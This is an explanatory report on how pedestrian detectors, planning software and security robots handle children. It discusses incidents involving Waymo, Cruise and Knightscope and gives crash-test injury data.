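# How driverless cars and mobile robots detect and respond to children

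## How does a machine detect a person, and in what sense is a child an edge case?

A driverless car has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that together do all the driving, and doesn't need a human to watch the road. Many ordinary cars have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent but otherwise leaves the driving to a person. Delivery robots on pavements and security robots in shopping centres are slower and lighter than cars, but they too must detect the people around them and avoid hitting them.

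Children are harder to detect than adults. They are shorter, a parked car can hide them completely, and they move abruptly. They are also scarce in the image collections from which the software learns. Some of the difficulty is physical and would remain whatever the designers did, but some comes from choices about which people to photograph and test on. Designers use the term "edge case" for situations they regard as rare or outside the normal range, and it tends to obscure the difference between these two causes.

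### From the sensor to the brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h along a residential street with vehicles parked on both sides. A seven-year-old stands between two of them and is about to step out.

Cameras record the street many times a second. Many driverless cars also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. It returns a cloud of points in which a child in the open road appears as a small upright cluster. Neither sensor can detect a child through an obstacle such as a van. Engineers use the term occlusion when an object hides all or part of a person. A car bonnet that leaves only a child's head and shoulders in view causes partial occlusion, while a delivery van usually hides the child completely. If sensing fails because of occlusion, darkness or dirt on a lens, the rest of the software has no data about the child and can at best drive as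 though someone might be there.

Next, software called the pedestrian detector finds people in camera or lidar data. It draws a bounding box around each person (a rectangle in an image, a three-dimensional box in lidar data) and gives the box a confidence score, say 0.9 for an adult in full view and 0.4 for a child half hidden behind a car bonnet. The developers set a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps the adult's box but discards the child's, even though the detector had picked up something in the right place. "Did not see the child" can therefore mean either that the detector produced no box or that the software discarded a box with a low score.

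Current detectors are neural networks that learn from images in which human labellers have already drawn the boxes. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight of them, some specialised for pedestrians and some general, which also detect cars and traffic lights. Some general detectors propose regions of the image that may hold an object and then classify each region, which is accurate but slow. Others do both steps in one pass, which is faster but produces more errors. Speed matters because a car travelling at 40 km/h covers eleven metres every second.

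A single image doesn't show how fast a child is moving, so tracking software links the detector's boxes from successive images into a path, which gives the child's direction and speed. If the child passes behind a lamp post and the software starts a new track on the other side, it loses the earlier path. Prediction software then extends the path a few seconds ahead. A program that extrapolates from past movement will predict that a child who has stood at the kerb for two seconds will keep standing there. In both cases, the system's estimate of where the child will be can be wrong even though the detector found the child.

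Planning software uses these predictions to choose the car's path and speed, and the brakes and steering carry out the choice. A car at speed *v* that takes a time *t* to react and then brakes with deceleration *a* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. Suppose a child steps out 10 metres ahead, the system takes half a second from the first image to full braking, and the tyres manage 7 metres per second squared on dry asphalt. From 40 km/h the car needs about 14.4 metres to stop, so it hits the child at about 28 km/h. From 30 km/h it needs about 9.1 metres and stops just short. The detector performs identically in both cases, and the outcomes differ because of the speed the planning software chose before the child came into view, when only a row of parked cars was visible. An investigator who concludes that a car "saw the child and did not slow down enough" therefore has reason to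 examine its earlier speed as well as its brakes.

A single crash can fit more than one of these descriptions. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, attributes the crash to a low-confidence detection, which would be a fault in the detector. According to the headline of the newspaper report Brandão cites for this, the car saw the pedestrian but did not swerve, which would be a fault at a later stage. Both accounts may be right, since a system can detect a person with low confidence and then fail to act on that detection. But they suggest different repairs, because more training images might raise the detector's confidence but would not help a car that fails to respond to a person it has already detected.

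### What counts as a miss

Researchers usually study the detector on its own, because this requires only labelled photographs, not a car. They compare the boxes human labellers drew around people with the boxes the detector drew. The standard way to decide whether two boxes mark the same person is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 100% and boxes that do not overlap score zero. Li and colleagues follow the usual practice and count a person as found when the score is above 50%.

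If a labeller's box around a child is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and a detector's box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000. The overlap is 60%, so the child counts as found. If the detector's box is 15 pixels too far to the right, the overlap falls to 2,500 out of 5,500, or about 45%, which is below the 50% threshold and counts as a miss. When the boxes are the same size and the error is purely sideways, the limit is always a third of the box's width, so a narrow box allows fewer pixels of error than a wide one. A braking system could probably still have used the box with 45% overlap. Some of the misses in published results are therefore badly placed boxes rather than complete failures to detect the child.

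The miss rate is the share of people really present that the detector fails to find:

miss rate = missed / (found + missed)

If 200 children appear in a set of images and the detector finds 150 of them, its miss rate for children is 50/200, or 25%. The miss rate does not count false alarms, so a detector that covered every image with boxes of every size would have a miss rate near zero. It would also be useless on the road, because the car would brake for shadows. Lowering a detector's confidence threshold makes it miss fewer people but report more people who are not there. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the number of false alarms at that threshold.

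The usual tests also leave out the hardest cases. Li and colleagues label only pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall in the image and have little or no occlusion, a convention called the "reasonable subset", because labellers can confidently tell a child from an adult only when the figure is large and clear. Brandão applies a similar filter to separate the effect of age from that of small boxes. Both reasons are sensible, but the seven-year-old between the parked vehicles would be left out of such a test until most of her body was out in the road.

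A test on single photographs can also exaggerate the danger. As Brandão points out, a car records the same pedestrian in many images as it approaches, so the detector gets repeated chances, and many driverless cars also have lidar. If a detector missed a child in 40% of images, and each miss were independent, it would miss the child in five images running only about 1% of the time. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, though. A dark coat against a dark hedge is as hard to detect in the fifth image as in the first, and if a child steps out ten metres ahead, the detector has little time for more attempts. The per-image miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a car would hit someone. Brandão also writes that a pedestrian whom the perception system misses will most likely be in a collision, but that is true only if the whole system keeps missing the person in image after image.

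### How many children there are, and how tall they are

The United States had about 72.0 million people under 18 on 1 July 2025, or 21.1% of its population of 341.8 million, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026). The Census Bureau puts the share of children under five at 5.4%. In the European Union, which has an older population, people under 15 made up 14.6% on 1 January 2024, ranging from 12.2% in Italy to 18.9% in Ireland, according to Eurostat's *Demography of Europe* (2025). The lower age limit accounts for part of the gap with the American figure. The U.S. Census Bureau's *United States and World Child Populations* gives the worldwide share of people under 18 as 29.4% in July 2024.

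An American child is about 90 cm tall at age two, 125 cm at seven and 155 cm at twelve. The newest national measurements come from a survey conducted from August 2021 to August 2023. *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults* (Fryar, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports them in two-year age bands, so the averages below differ slightly from these round figures.

| Age | Average height, male | Average height, female |
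|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 95.2 cm | 94.4 cm |
| 6–7 | 122.6 cm | 122.7 cm |
| 12–13 | 162.0 cm | 156.4 cm |
| 20 and over | 175.1 cm | 161.2 cm |

Children vary widely in height. One in twenty girls aged two or three is shorter than 83 cm, while the average boy of twelve or thirteen is slightly taller than the average woman, and one in twenty boys that age is taller than 176 cm. This variation affects who counts as a child in a detection study. Li and colleagues' labellers had to judge age from people's bodies in photographs, and Brandão defined a child as a human between birth and puberty. Tall thirteen-year-olds were probably counted as adults, so the children in such studies are likely to be smaller and younger, on the whole, than the under-18s in a census.

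### Rare in the world, or rare in the data

Whether something is an edge case depends on which distribution of situations one considers. For a machine in use, the relevant one is the deployment distribution, which consists of the situations the machine actually meets and how often it meets each. A car whose route passes a primary school meets dozens of children at the start and end of the school day and hardly any at eleven in the morning. A lorry on a motorway at night meets almost none. Designers also write down an operational design domain, the conditions in which the machine is designed to work, for instance "mapped city streets, up to 60 km/h, no snow". The machine may still meet conditions outside that domain.

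An edge case can be a situation that rarely happens, such as a loose horse on a motorway, or one that a dataset or specification rarely includes, however often it happens. Children as a group are the second kind. They make up roughly a seventh to a fifth of the population in the European Union and the United States, depending on the age limit, but only about 3% of the pedestrians whose age Li and colleagues labelled in four sets of driving images.

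Part of the shortfall may be real, because children's share of the population can differ from their share of the people on the street. Brandão notes that children are often in school during working hours, so pictures taken then will contain few of them. Those pictures accurately show the street at that hour, but the people collecting the data chose when to record, and a car in service also drives at half past three, after school.

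Particular events involving children can be rare in the world too. A dart-out is a pedestrian's sudden entry into the road from behind an obstruction, and a given car may well never meet one by a toddler at dusk in the rain. But if such an event happened once in every million kilometres of city driving, a company whose cars covered a million kilometres a week should expect one a week. "Edge case" is a fair name for that event but not for toddlers in general, whom the same cars will have passed on the pavement many times.

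A specification can also unintentionally make children an edge case. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height and inversely proportional to their distance from the camera, so a 90 cm two-year-old drops below a 50-pixel cut-off at about half the distance that a 175 cm man does. A test that applies this cut-off to everyone excludes the toddler over a long stretch of road where it still includes the man. An operational design domain that lists "pedestrians" without giving heights or ages has a similar gap, since a developer could satisfy it on paper by testing only with adults.

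## What has happened between driverless cars and children?

Few collisions between driverless cars and children have been recorded. A Waymo car struck a girl in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, only the second time one of the company's cars had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was by then running driverless taxis in half a dozen American cities. The best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026 involve its cars. A company with a small fleet has had fewer chances to encounter children, so a lack of recorded collisions is not evidence that its cars handle children better.

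American companies must report crashes of driverless cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can require recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but cannot enforce them. Near misses are much harder to count, because they usually come to light only when somebody complains or a camera records them. In 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and the agency's initial report described the total number of relevant pedestrian incidents as "unknown", according to 404 Media's *Feds have no idea how many times Cruise driverless cars hit pedestrians*. One reason was that the public had no easy way to report unsafe driving by such cars to the agency. Nobody can tell from records like these how often driverless cars endanger children.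 The individual cases are still useful, because several are detailed enough to show which stage between the sensor and the brake went wrong, or which stage critics blame.

### The crash in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of an elementary school. The empty car then turned left and drove north on the next street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the right rear door of the last one, went round its front and hurried across the road through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a very large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked, hit her near its front-right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance.

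This sequence comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report that draws on video from a school surveillance camera and from the car itself. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a blog post published five days after the crash, Waymo also claims that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before touching her. The NTSB report confirms that the car braked, but it gives neither the moment of detection nor the speed at impact, so Waymo is the only public source for both. The girl's light injuries and the very short distance the car took to stop after hitting her are consistent with a slow impact.

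The official accounts differ about the SUV. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation, describes the child running from behind a double-parked SUV, and most news reports repeated this. The NTSB, which had the video, puts the SUV in a queue for a stop sign. The SUV blocks the view in both versions, but the queue gives an approaching driver more reason to expect children. A double-parked SUV might be empty, while cars queuing outside a school at drop-off time probably have children in them, some of whom may get out before their car reaches the front.

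The speed limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, but a stretch with a 15 mph limit ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before that point. Newton infers in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car was probably breaking the lower limit moments earlier. It may have been, but a car accelerating normally gains 2 mph in about five metres, and this one had recently made a turn. It could also have left the slower stretch at 15 mph and reached 17 mph just before the girl appeared. The car's speed log would show which happened. Newton also says the NTSB concluded that the car did not behave recklessly, but the preliminary report contains no such finding and does not determine a probable cause.

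NHTSA opened its investigation, PE26001, on 28 January. It covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system. NHTSA is mainly asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to a school at drop-off time and the young pedestrians around it. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to the notice. NHTSA also wants to know how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to posted speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB reports that after the impact a remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency number and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. NHTSA seems not to have reached a conclusion yet. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned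 the Santa Monica investigation in November without giving an outcome.

If Waymo's account is right, the detector and brakes worked about as well as they could have, since the Suburban hid the girl until she stepped out. Any failure would then be in the planning software, which set the speed at 17 mph on a street where a child might step out at any moment. NHTSA's main question is about planning. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* reports that, according to Santa Monica police, the girl entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the guard on duty. That may affect legal fault, but it matters less for how a car should drive past a school, since nine-year-olds often cross in the wrong place.

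### What would an attentive driver have done?

In its blog post, Waymo also says that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph (23 km/h) "in this same situation". Waymo says the reduction from 14 mph to under 6 mph demonstrates its system's safety benefit.

The model is called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Victor (2021), in slides on Waymo's safety methods, describes this driver as "attentive with eyes always on the conflict". The modellers use real traffic conflicts in which a driver was looking at the road and was not drunk, drowsy or otherwise impaired. They estimate when another road user's behaviour would have become surprising to that driver, measure how long the driver then took to respond, and fit a model to the results. To judge a new crash, they put a simulated driver in place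 of the driverless car, let it respond after the delay the model predicts, and calculate the speed at which the car would hit the other person.

This standard is demanding in one respect. Unlike real drivers, the simulated driver never looks at a phone, talks to passengers or gets tired, so a car that responds faster than it does will respond faster than most people most of the time. But the comparison covers only what the driver does once the conflict begins. Waymo's phrase "in this same situation" suggests that the simulated driver approached at 17 mph, as the car did, although the post gives only the simulation's result and not its inputs.

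Waymo's comparison implies that its car began braking about three-tenths of a second sooner than an attentive person would have, assuming that both approached at 17 mph and braked at the earlier example's 7 metres per second squared. The car would need about 3.6 metres of braking to slow to 6 mph before contact, while the person, still doing 14 mph at contact, would have braked for only about 1.3 metres. At 17 mph, it takes about three-tenths of a second to cover the 2.3-metre difference.

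The table below assumes response times of 0.5 seconds for the car and 0.8 seconds for the human driver. These illustrative values were chosen because they reproduce Waymo's two figures at 17 mph. The child comes into view about 7.4 metres ahead in every row, and only the approach speed changes.

| Approach speed | Waymo's car hits the child at | An attentive human hits the child at |
|---|---|---|
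| 12 mph | stops in time | stops in time |
| 15 mph | stops in time | about 9 mph |
| 17 mph | about 6 mph | about 14 mph |
| 25 mph | about 22 mph | 25 mph |

Other pairs of response times three-tenths of a second apart give much the same pattern. At 15 mph, the limit that applied 12 metres back, Waymo's car stops short of the girl. A human driving at 12 mph also stops in time, despite responding more slowly. A human driving at the legal limit of 25 mph hits her before braking. The calculation assumes the girl stands still, which if anything understates the benefit of driving slower. She was crossing from the car's left and the car's right-hand side hit her, so she had already crossed most of its front, and a car arriving slightly later might have missed her.

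The dispute is therefore mostly about which human driver to compare the car with. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, objects to companies calling such crashes unavoidable. His *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* argues that the claim is unconvincing once one asks how a careful and competent driver would have responded to the risk in the surroundings. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* applies this standard to the Santa Monica crash. It argues that a careful driver who sees double-parked vehicles, a crossing guard and children slows down before any child runs out, expecting that one might.

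Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies autonomous vehicles, told KQED that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers. Riggs also said the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. The bottom row of the table supports this. If the typical parent drives down that street at 25 mph, replacing the parent with a Waymo car makes the street safer for children, even if the car drives faster than it should.

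Riggs and Koopman can both be right, because Riggs compares the car with the drivers who actually pass the school, while Koopman compares it with careful drivers. Koopman's standard is harder to turn into a number. Nobody has published a measurement of how fast careful drivers pass that school at half past eight, and "careful" could mean 15 mph to one person and 8 to another. But his standard fits NHTSA's question better. NHTSA is asking whether the car showed appropriate caution, which depends on how it drove in the seconds before the girl appeared. A model of how quickly someone brakes afterwards is little help with that, so the car could have been going too fast even if Waymo's figure of 14 mph is exactly right.

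### Stopped school buses

American traffic laws generally require drivers to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus. A bus hides a child even more thoroughly than a Suburban does. Drivers must stop whether or not they can see anybody, so a child's safety doesn't depend on a driver spotting the child in time. To obey the rule, a driverless car needs to recognise only the bus and its signals, which are large, brightly coloured and designed to attract attention.

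Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly in the school year that began in August 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October after a media report of one incident. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to the company, describes the incident. A Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, turned left around it, and drove away past the extended stop arm on the other side of the bus.

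More incidents followed in Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on its buses. By late November it had documented 19 cases of a Waymo car illegally passing a stopped bus. In one, according to Claims Journal, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more cases. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. In an e-mail titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it had a software fix (Topka, 2025). Waymo declined the district's request and, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, gave no reason.

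In December Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles, which for a driverless fleet means updating it without taking the cars to a garage. The company acknowledged a flaw that made cars slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on when they should have waited. Waymo believed that updates in place by 17 November had already "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

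The flaw Waymo described is in planning. A car that slows or stops for a bus has evidently detected something that calls for stopping, so the error is in its decision to go. The faulty software may also have been quite new. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November. If the August release introduced the flaw, the miles that Waymo's cars had driven safely on earlier software were little evidence of how they would behave around buses that autumn. But Texas schools reopen in August after the summer, so an older flaw could have come to light at the same time. Koopman raises both possibilities and thinks each reflects badly on Waymo, which either failed to notice an old problem or failed to catch a new one before release.

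Violations continued after the update. The clearest account of a later one is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which uses video to reconstruct an incident on 12 January 2026. In this case, a person made the decisive mistake. A bus in Austin had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. There was no crash.

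The car's software had stopped the car and identified the object as a possible school bus. The only uncertainty was about the signals. Referring that kind of doubt to a human is reasonable, but safety then depends partly on the human's answer, which here was wrong. The stop arms stayed out the whole time, so the car's cameras might have contradicted the "No", which raises the question of why the car relied on it. In the letter of 3 December, nearly six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo what part remote assistance plays in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped bus.

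Five human drivers also passed the bus at that stop: three in the lane beside it, a fourth in the lane next to the Waymo car, and a fifth following the Waymo car. Incidents like this make it hard to say whether Waymo's cars are worse than people around school buses. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, thinks they have been much worse, perhaps by a factor of ten, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis. A proper comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered and how many they passed legally. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each vehicle. Riggs looked into the Austin cases and told KQED that they were not all alike and that Waymo's cars were not entirely at fault in every one.

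Even if the rates turned out to be equal, there would be a reason to treat human drivers and Waymo's cars differently. Koopman reports that only about 2% of the people who pass buses illegally in Austin reoffend. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a fault in it can cause violations by many cars, as if one driver kept reoffending. Koopman points out that a person who committed dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence. Shared software should also make a fault easier to fix, since one update reaches every car. Riggs expected that once the company had issued a patch, the fleet "shouldn't repeat the same error twice".

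That expectation has not held up. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) put the Austin district's count at 20 by early January and reported further incidents on 12 and 14 January, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, the day of the Santa Monica crash. On 9 November NHTSA announced a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the reported incidents took place after the date in November 2025 by which Waymo said every affected car had the new software. It intends to find out what caused them, which may not be the original flaw. If many of the later cases resemble the one on 12 January, the remedy will have to include the remote agents' training and tools as well as the cars' software.

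### A toddler in a crosswalk, and a teenager's foot

On 28 August 2026, Ben Fisher was walking with his two-year-old daughter in Noe Valley, a residential district of San Francisco, when she fell in a crosswalk. Fisher saw a Waymo car that had been waiting at a nearby stop sign begin to move into the intersection as she stumbled. He rushed between the car and the child with her stroller, and the car stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. "I think my child could have very easily been killed," he said. Waymo replied that its sensors had detected both pedestrians and that the car had already stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) gives both accounts, relying on reporting by the *San Francisco Chronicle*.

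Nobody alleges that the pedestrian detector failed, even though a two-year-old lying on the road is about as small as a pedestrian gets. Fisher himself said that the car appeared to have detected them, because it was displaying a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians. The two sides disagree over whether the car stopped by itself or because a man with a stroller got in its way. The times in the car's log could settle this, but the four-metre gap does not, because it shows where the car stopped and not when it began to brake.

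Waymo's answer, at least as Maxwell reports it, also does not explain why the car set off from the stop sign while a man and a small child were in the crosswalk. Perhaps the software predicted that they would be clear by the time the car arrived, which would have been sensible for two people walking steadily. But toddlers often fall over, and a prediction that allows for this would keep the car waiting a little longer. If anything failed in the driving, it was probably the prediction or the plan built on it.

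The car also failed to communicate effectively with Fisher. He saw its yield signal, but his daughter was on the ground in front of the car, and he understandably did not trust the signal enough to wait and see whether the car would stop. A human driver could have raised a hand or caught his eye. Waymo said that the car had operated safely and that the company was still working on how its cars communicate their movements to pedestrians.

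In November 2025, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. KQED, citing a federal incident report, writes that the car stayed there until emergency crews lifted its right side, and that the boy went to hospital with moderate foot injuries. A Waymo spokesperson said that he had opened the door while the car was travelling at 35 mph and had tried to get out before it came to a complete stop. The officer who attended overheard the boy saying that the car had told him to get out in the middle of the street. These accounts are hard to reconcile without the recordings from inside the car.

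In both accounts, the car came to rest on a person and stayed there. Staying still may have been safest, because a car that cannot identify what is underneath it could make an injury worse by moving, as an accident involving Cruise had shown two years earlier.

### The Cruise documents

Developers have long known that children call for special treatment. Korosec (2015) reported in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* that Google was teaching its prototypes, the forerunners of Waymo's cars, to recognise children better and to act more cautiously around them, even when they were wearing Halloween costumes. To do this, the software has to tell children from adults and then drive differently around children.

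In November 2023 the news site The Intercept reported on internal documents from Cruise, which had run driverless taxis in San Francisco until the previous month. According to one safety assessment, Cruise's cars "may not exercise additional care around children". The documents also described a test in which a car detected a dummy the size of a small child but still struck it at 28 mph (45 km/h).

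The dummy test would have counted as a success in a study of pedestrian detectors, because the software detected the dummy. The failure came later, in predicting where the dummy would be, planning a path around it or braking for it. The sentence about additional care also concerns more than detection. A car can detect every child on a street and still pass them at the same speed and distance as it would adults, which is dangerous if children are more likely to change direction without warning. Some reports on the documents said only that Cruise's cars struggled to detect children, which doesn't describe the dummy test, because the car hit the dummy after detecting it.

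Cruise had also cut back its daytime driving so that its cars would encounter fewer children. This precaution makes sense because it reduces the risk to children without changing the software, but it also makes a fleet's safety record harder to interpret. A company whose cars drive mostly at night can log many miles without hitting a child, but those miles are weak evidence of how the cars would behave outside a school as children leave.

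Cruise denied that its cars failed to detect children or to take appropriate care around them. Engineers are supposed to list what might go wrong in an internal safety assessment, and a company that kept no such list would be more worrying. A single test in which a car hits a dummy is also not enough to establish a failure rate. But the documents do show that people inside Cruise regarded its cars' behaviour around children as an unresolved safety problem while those cars were carrying passengers on public streets.

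Little evidence was available outside Cruise. 404 Media describes a video, posted on Reddit, in which a Cruise car accelerates into a crosswalk while two women and two children are slowly crossing. The person who posted it wrote that the car had illegally gone through a stop sign and nearly run them over. The car may have failed to detect the group, misjudged how fast they would walk or chosen the wrong moment to go, but viewers can't tell which from a bystander's recording.

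Cruise's decline began in October 2023, when a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked an adult pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which struck and then dragged her. California suspended the company's permits to operate without drivers after Cruise officials misrepresented what had happened. Fortune (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned within weeks and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and almost a quarter of its workforce. It adds that a later report found the disclosures to regulators inadequate but not deliberately deceptive. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding the service.

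NHTSA has since asked Waymo about the issue raised by the Cruise documents. In its Santa Monica investigation, the agency requested documents on how Waymo's cars "detect and classify children and groups of children". It also asked how the company maps school zones and determines the speed limit in them. Waymo repeats these requests in its formal reply.

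## What happens when security and delivery robots share floors and pavements with children?

Security robots and delivery robots travel at about walking pace, so they need much less room to stop than a car. Suppose a robot takes half a second to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, gently enough to stay upright. At 1 mph (1.6 km/h) it stops within about 27 cm, and at 3 mph (4.8 km/h) within about 1.1 metres. If a child steps out from behind a pillar two metres ahead, the robot can stop in time at either speed.

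Security and delivery robots come much closer to people than cars normally do. Children walk up to them, touch them and run into them, and a toddler's head is often level with the robot's body. The best-known injury to a child, in a Californian shopping centre in 2016, involved a robot that typically moved at about 1 mph.

### The Stanford Shopping Center incident

Knightscope, a company in Mountain View, California, rents out a security robot called the K5. In 2016 the K5 stood 5 feet (1.5 metres) tall, weighed 300 pounds (136 kg) and patrolled without a remote operator. On 7 July that year, a K5 collided with a 16-month-old boy, Harwin Cheng, who was walking with his parents at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto.

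Harwin's mother, Tiffany Teng, said that the robot hit his head, knocked him face down, kept moving and rolled over his right foot. According to The Mercury News' *Stanford Shopping Center* (2016), she screamed and pushed against the robot but could not stop it, and her husband had to pull the boy away. Harwin had a swollen foot and a scraped leg but no serious injuries.

Knightscope gave a different account in a statement reproduced in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016). According to the company, the boy ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then ran backwards into its front quarter, the robot stopped, and he fell. The company said the robot's sensors registered no vibration alert and its motors did not report the fault that an obstacle would trigger. The robot resumed its patrol once his parents had picked him up.

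The two sides may largely agree about the first contact. KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident* reports that Teng saw her son bump into the robot before it ran over his foot. If a toddler and a robot are both moving, each can be said to have hit the other. Their disagreement over whether the robot kept going afterwards matters more, because a machine that heavy should stop when it touches a child, whoever caused the contact.

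The robot's data could probably settle this. Knightscope's November 2016 offering circular for investors lists the K5's sensors, including wheel encoders, which measure how far the wheels turn and would show whether the robot moved forward after the contact. An inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, might have recorded a jolt if a wheel went over the foot. If Teng was pushing against the robot while it was still driving forward, its motors should have drawn more current. The K5 also records video in all directions.

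Knightscope described some of this evidence but does not seem to have published any of it. Stacy Stephens, a vice president, told KTVU that the video shows the robot veering away and stopping, and the boy looking back at his parents before running into it. Teng replied that the camera angles might not have captured everything. She could be right even if the robot films in every direction, because its cameras could still miss a foot beside a wheel.

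The lack of a vibration alert only weakly supports the company's account. The robot may never have run over the foot, or a toddler's foot may be too small and soft to trigger the alert. Knightscope could have checked by driving a K5 over a dummy's foot. Archer News' *Will robocops return to patrol at shopping center after incident?* notes that the company's report did not explain the lack of an alert. The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) says Knightscope agreed its sensors had failed, but the company never said so. The injury slightly favours Teng's account, because a wheel is more likely than a fall to cause a swollen foot.

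Teng also said that a security guard had told her a robot had hurt another child a few days earlier. Knightscope said its robots had covered more than 25,000 miles without a reported incident. Both statements could be true if nobody had reported the earlier case to the company.

The shopping centre took its K5s out of service while it investigated. Knightscope apologised and invited the family to its headquarters, where, according to ABC7 News, it promised that a new version of the robot was coming. ABC7 didn't report what would change. In its offering circular, Knightscope acknowledged that it had "limited experience" of operating in crowded places and that collisions were possible, but it didn't mention Harwin's case. It added that the K5's top speed of 3 mph was "unlikely to lead to any significant damage".

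The K5 has changed since then, but Knightscope does not appear to have linked any change to the incident. When Knightscope announced the fifth generation in December 2023, it listed a wider stance and cameras raised to near eye level, presumably an adult's. Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025) reports that the robot has six lidar sensors and weighs 420 pounds (190 kg). The lidar might help it detect a toddler close by, depending on where the sensors point, but the extra weight would make being run over more dangerous.

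### How badly can a slow robot hurt a child?

In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a mobility device on rails into two dummies at a Swiss car-crash facility. One dummy represented a child aged three to five, 1.05 metres tall and weighing 15 kg, and the other represented an average American man. The device weighed 60 kg on its own, similar to some delivery and cleaning robots, and 133 kg with a dummy passenger aboard, close to the weight of the 2016 K5.

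They assessed blows to the head with the head injury criterion, or HIC:

HIC = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × *ā*^2.5

Here *ā* is the head's average acceleration, in multiples of gravity, between times *t*₁ and *t*₂. Testers choose the interval, up to 15 milliseconds long, that gives the highest HIC. Doubling the acceleration over the same interval multiplies the HIC by about 5.7, so a modest increase in speed can make a harmless bump dangerous.

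The table gives the results for the 133 kg device. For the child, a serious injury means level 3 or above on the scale that car-crash testers use. A broken shin counts as a moderate injury, level 2.

| Impact speed | Blow to the child's head | Blow to the child's chest | Blow to the man's shin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s (3.6 km/h) | HIC 10, very low | no significant risk | 8% risk of fracture |
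| 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h) | HIC 44, very low | no significant risk | 15% risk of fracture |
| 3.1 m/s (11.1 km/h) | HIC 549, 14% risk of serious injury | 51% risk of serious injury | 33% risk of fracture |

A robot that hits a man on the shin can hit a small child on the head or chest. Paez-Granados and Billard found a 20% risk of serious neck injury to the child at the top speed. The car industry accepts a 5% risk of serious injury.

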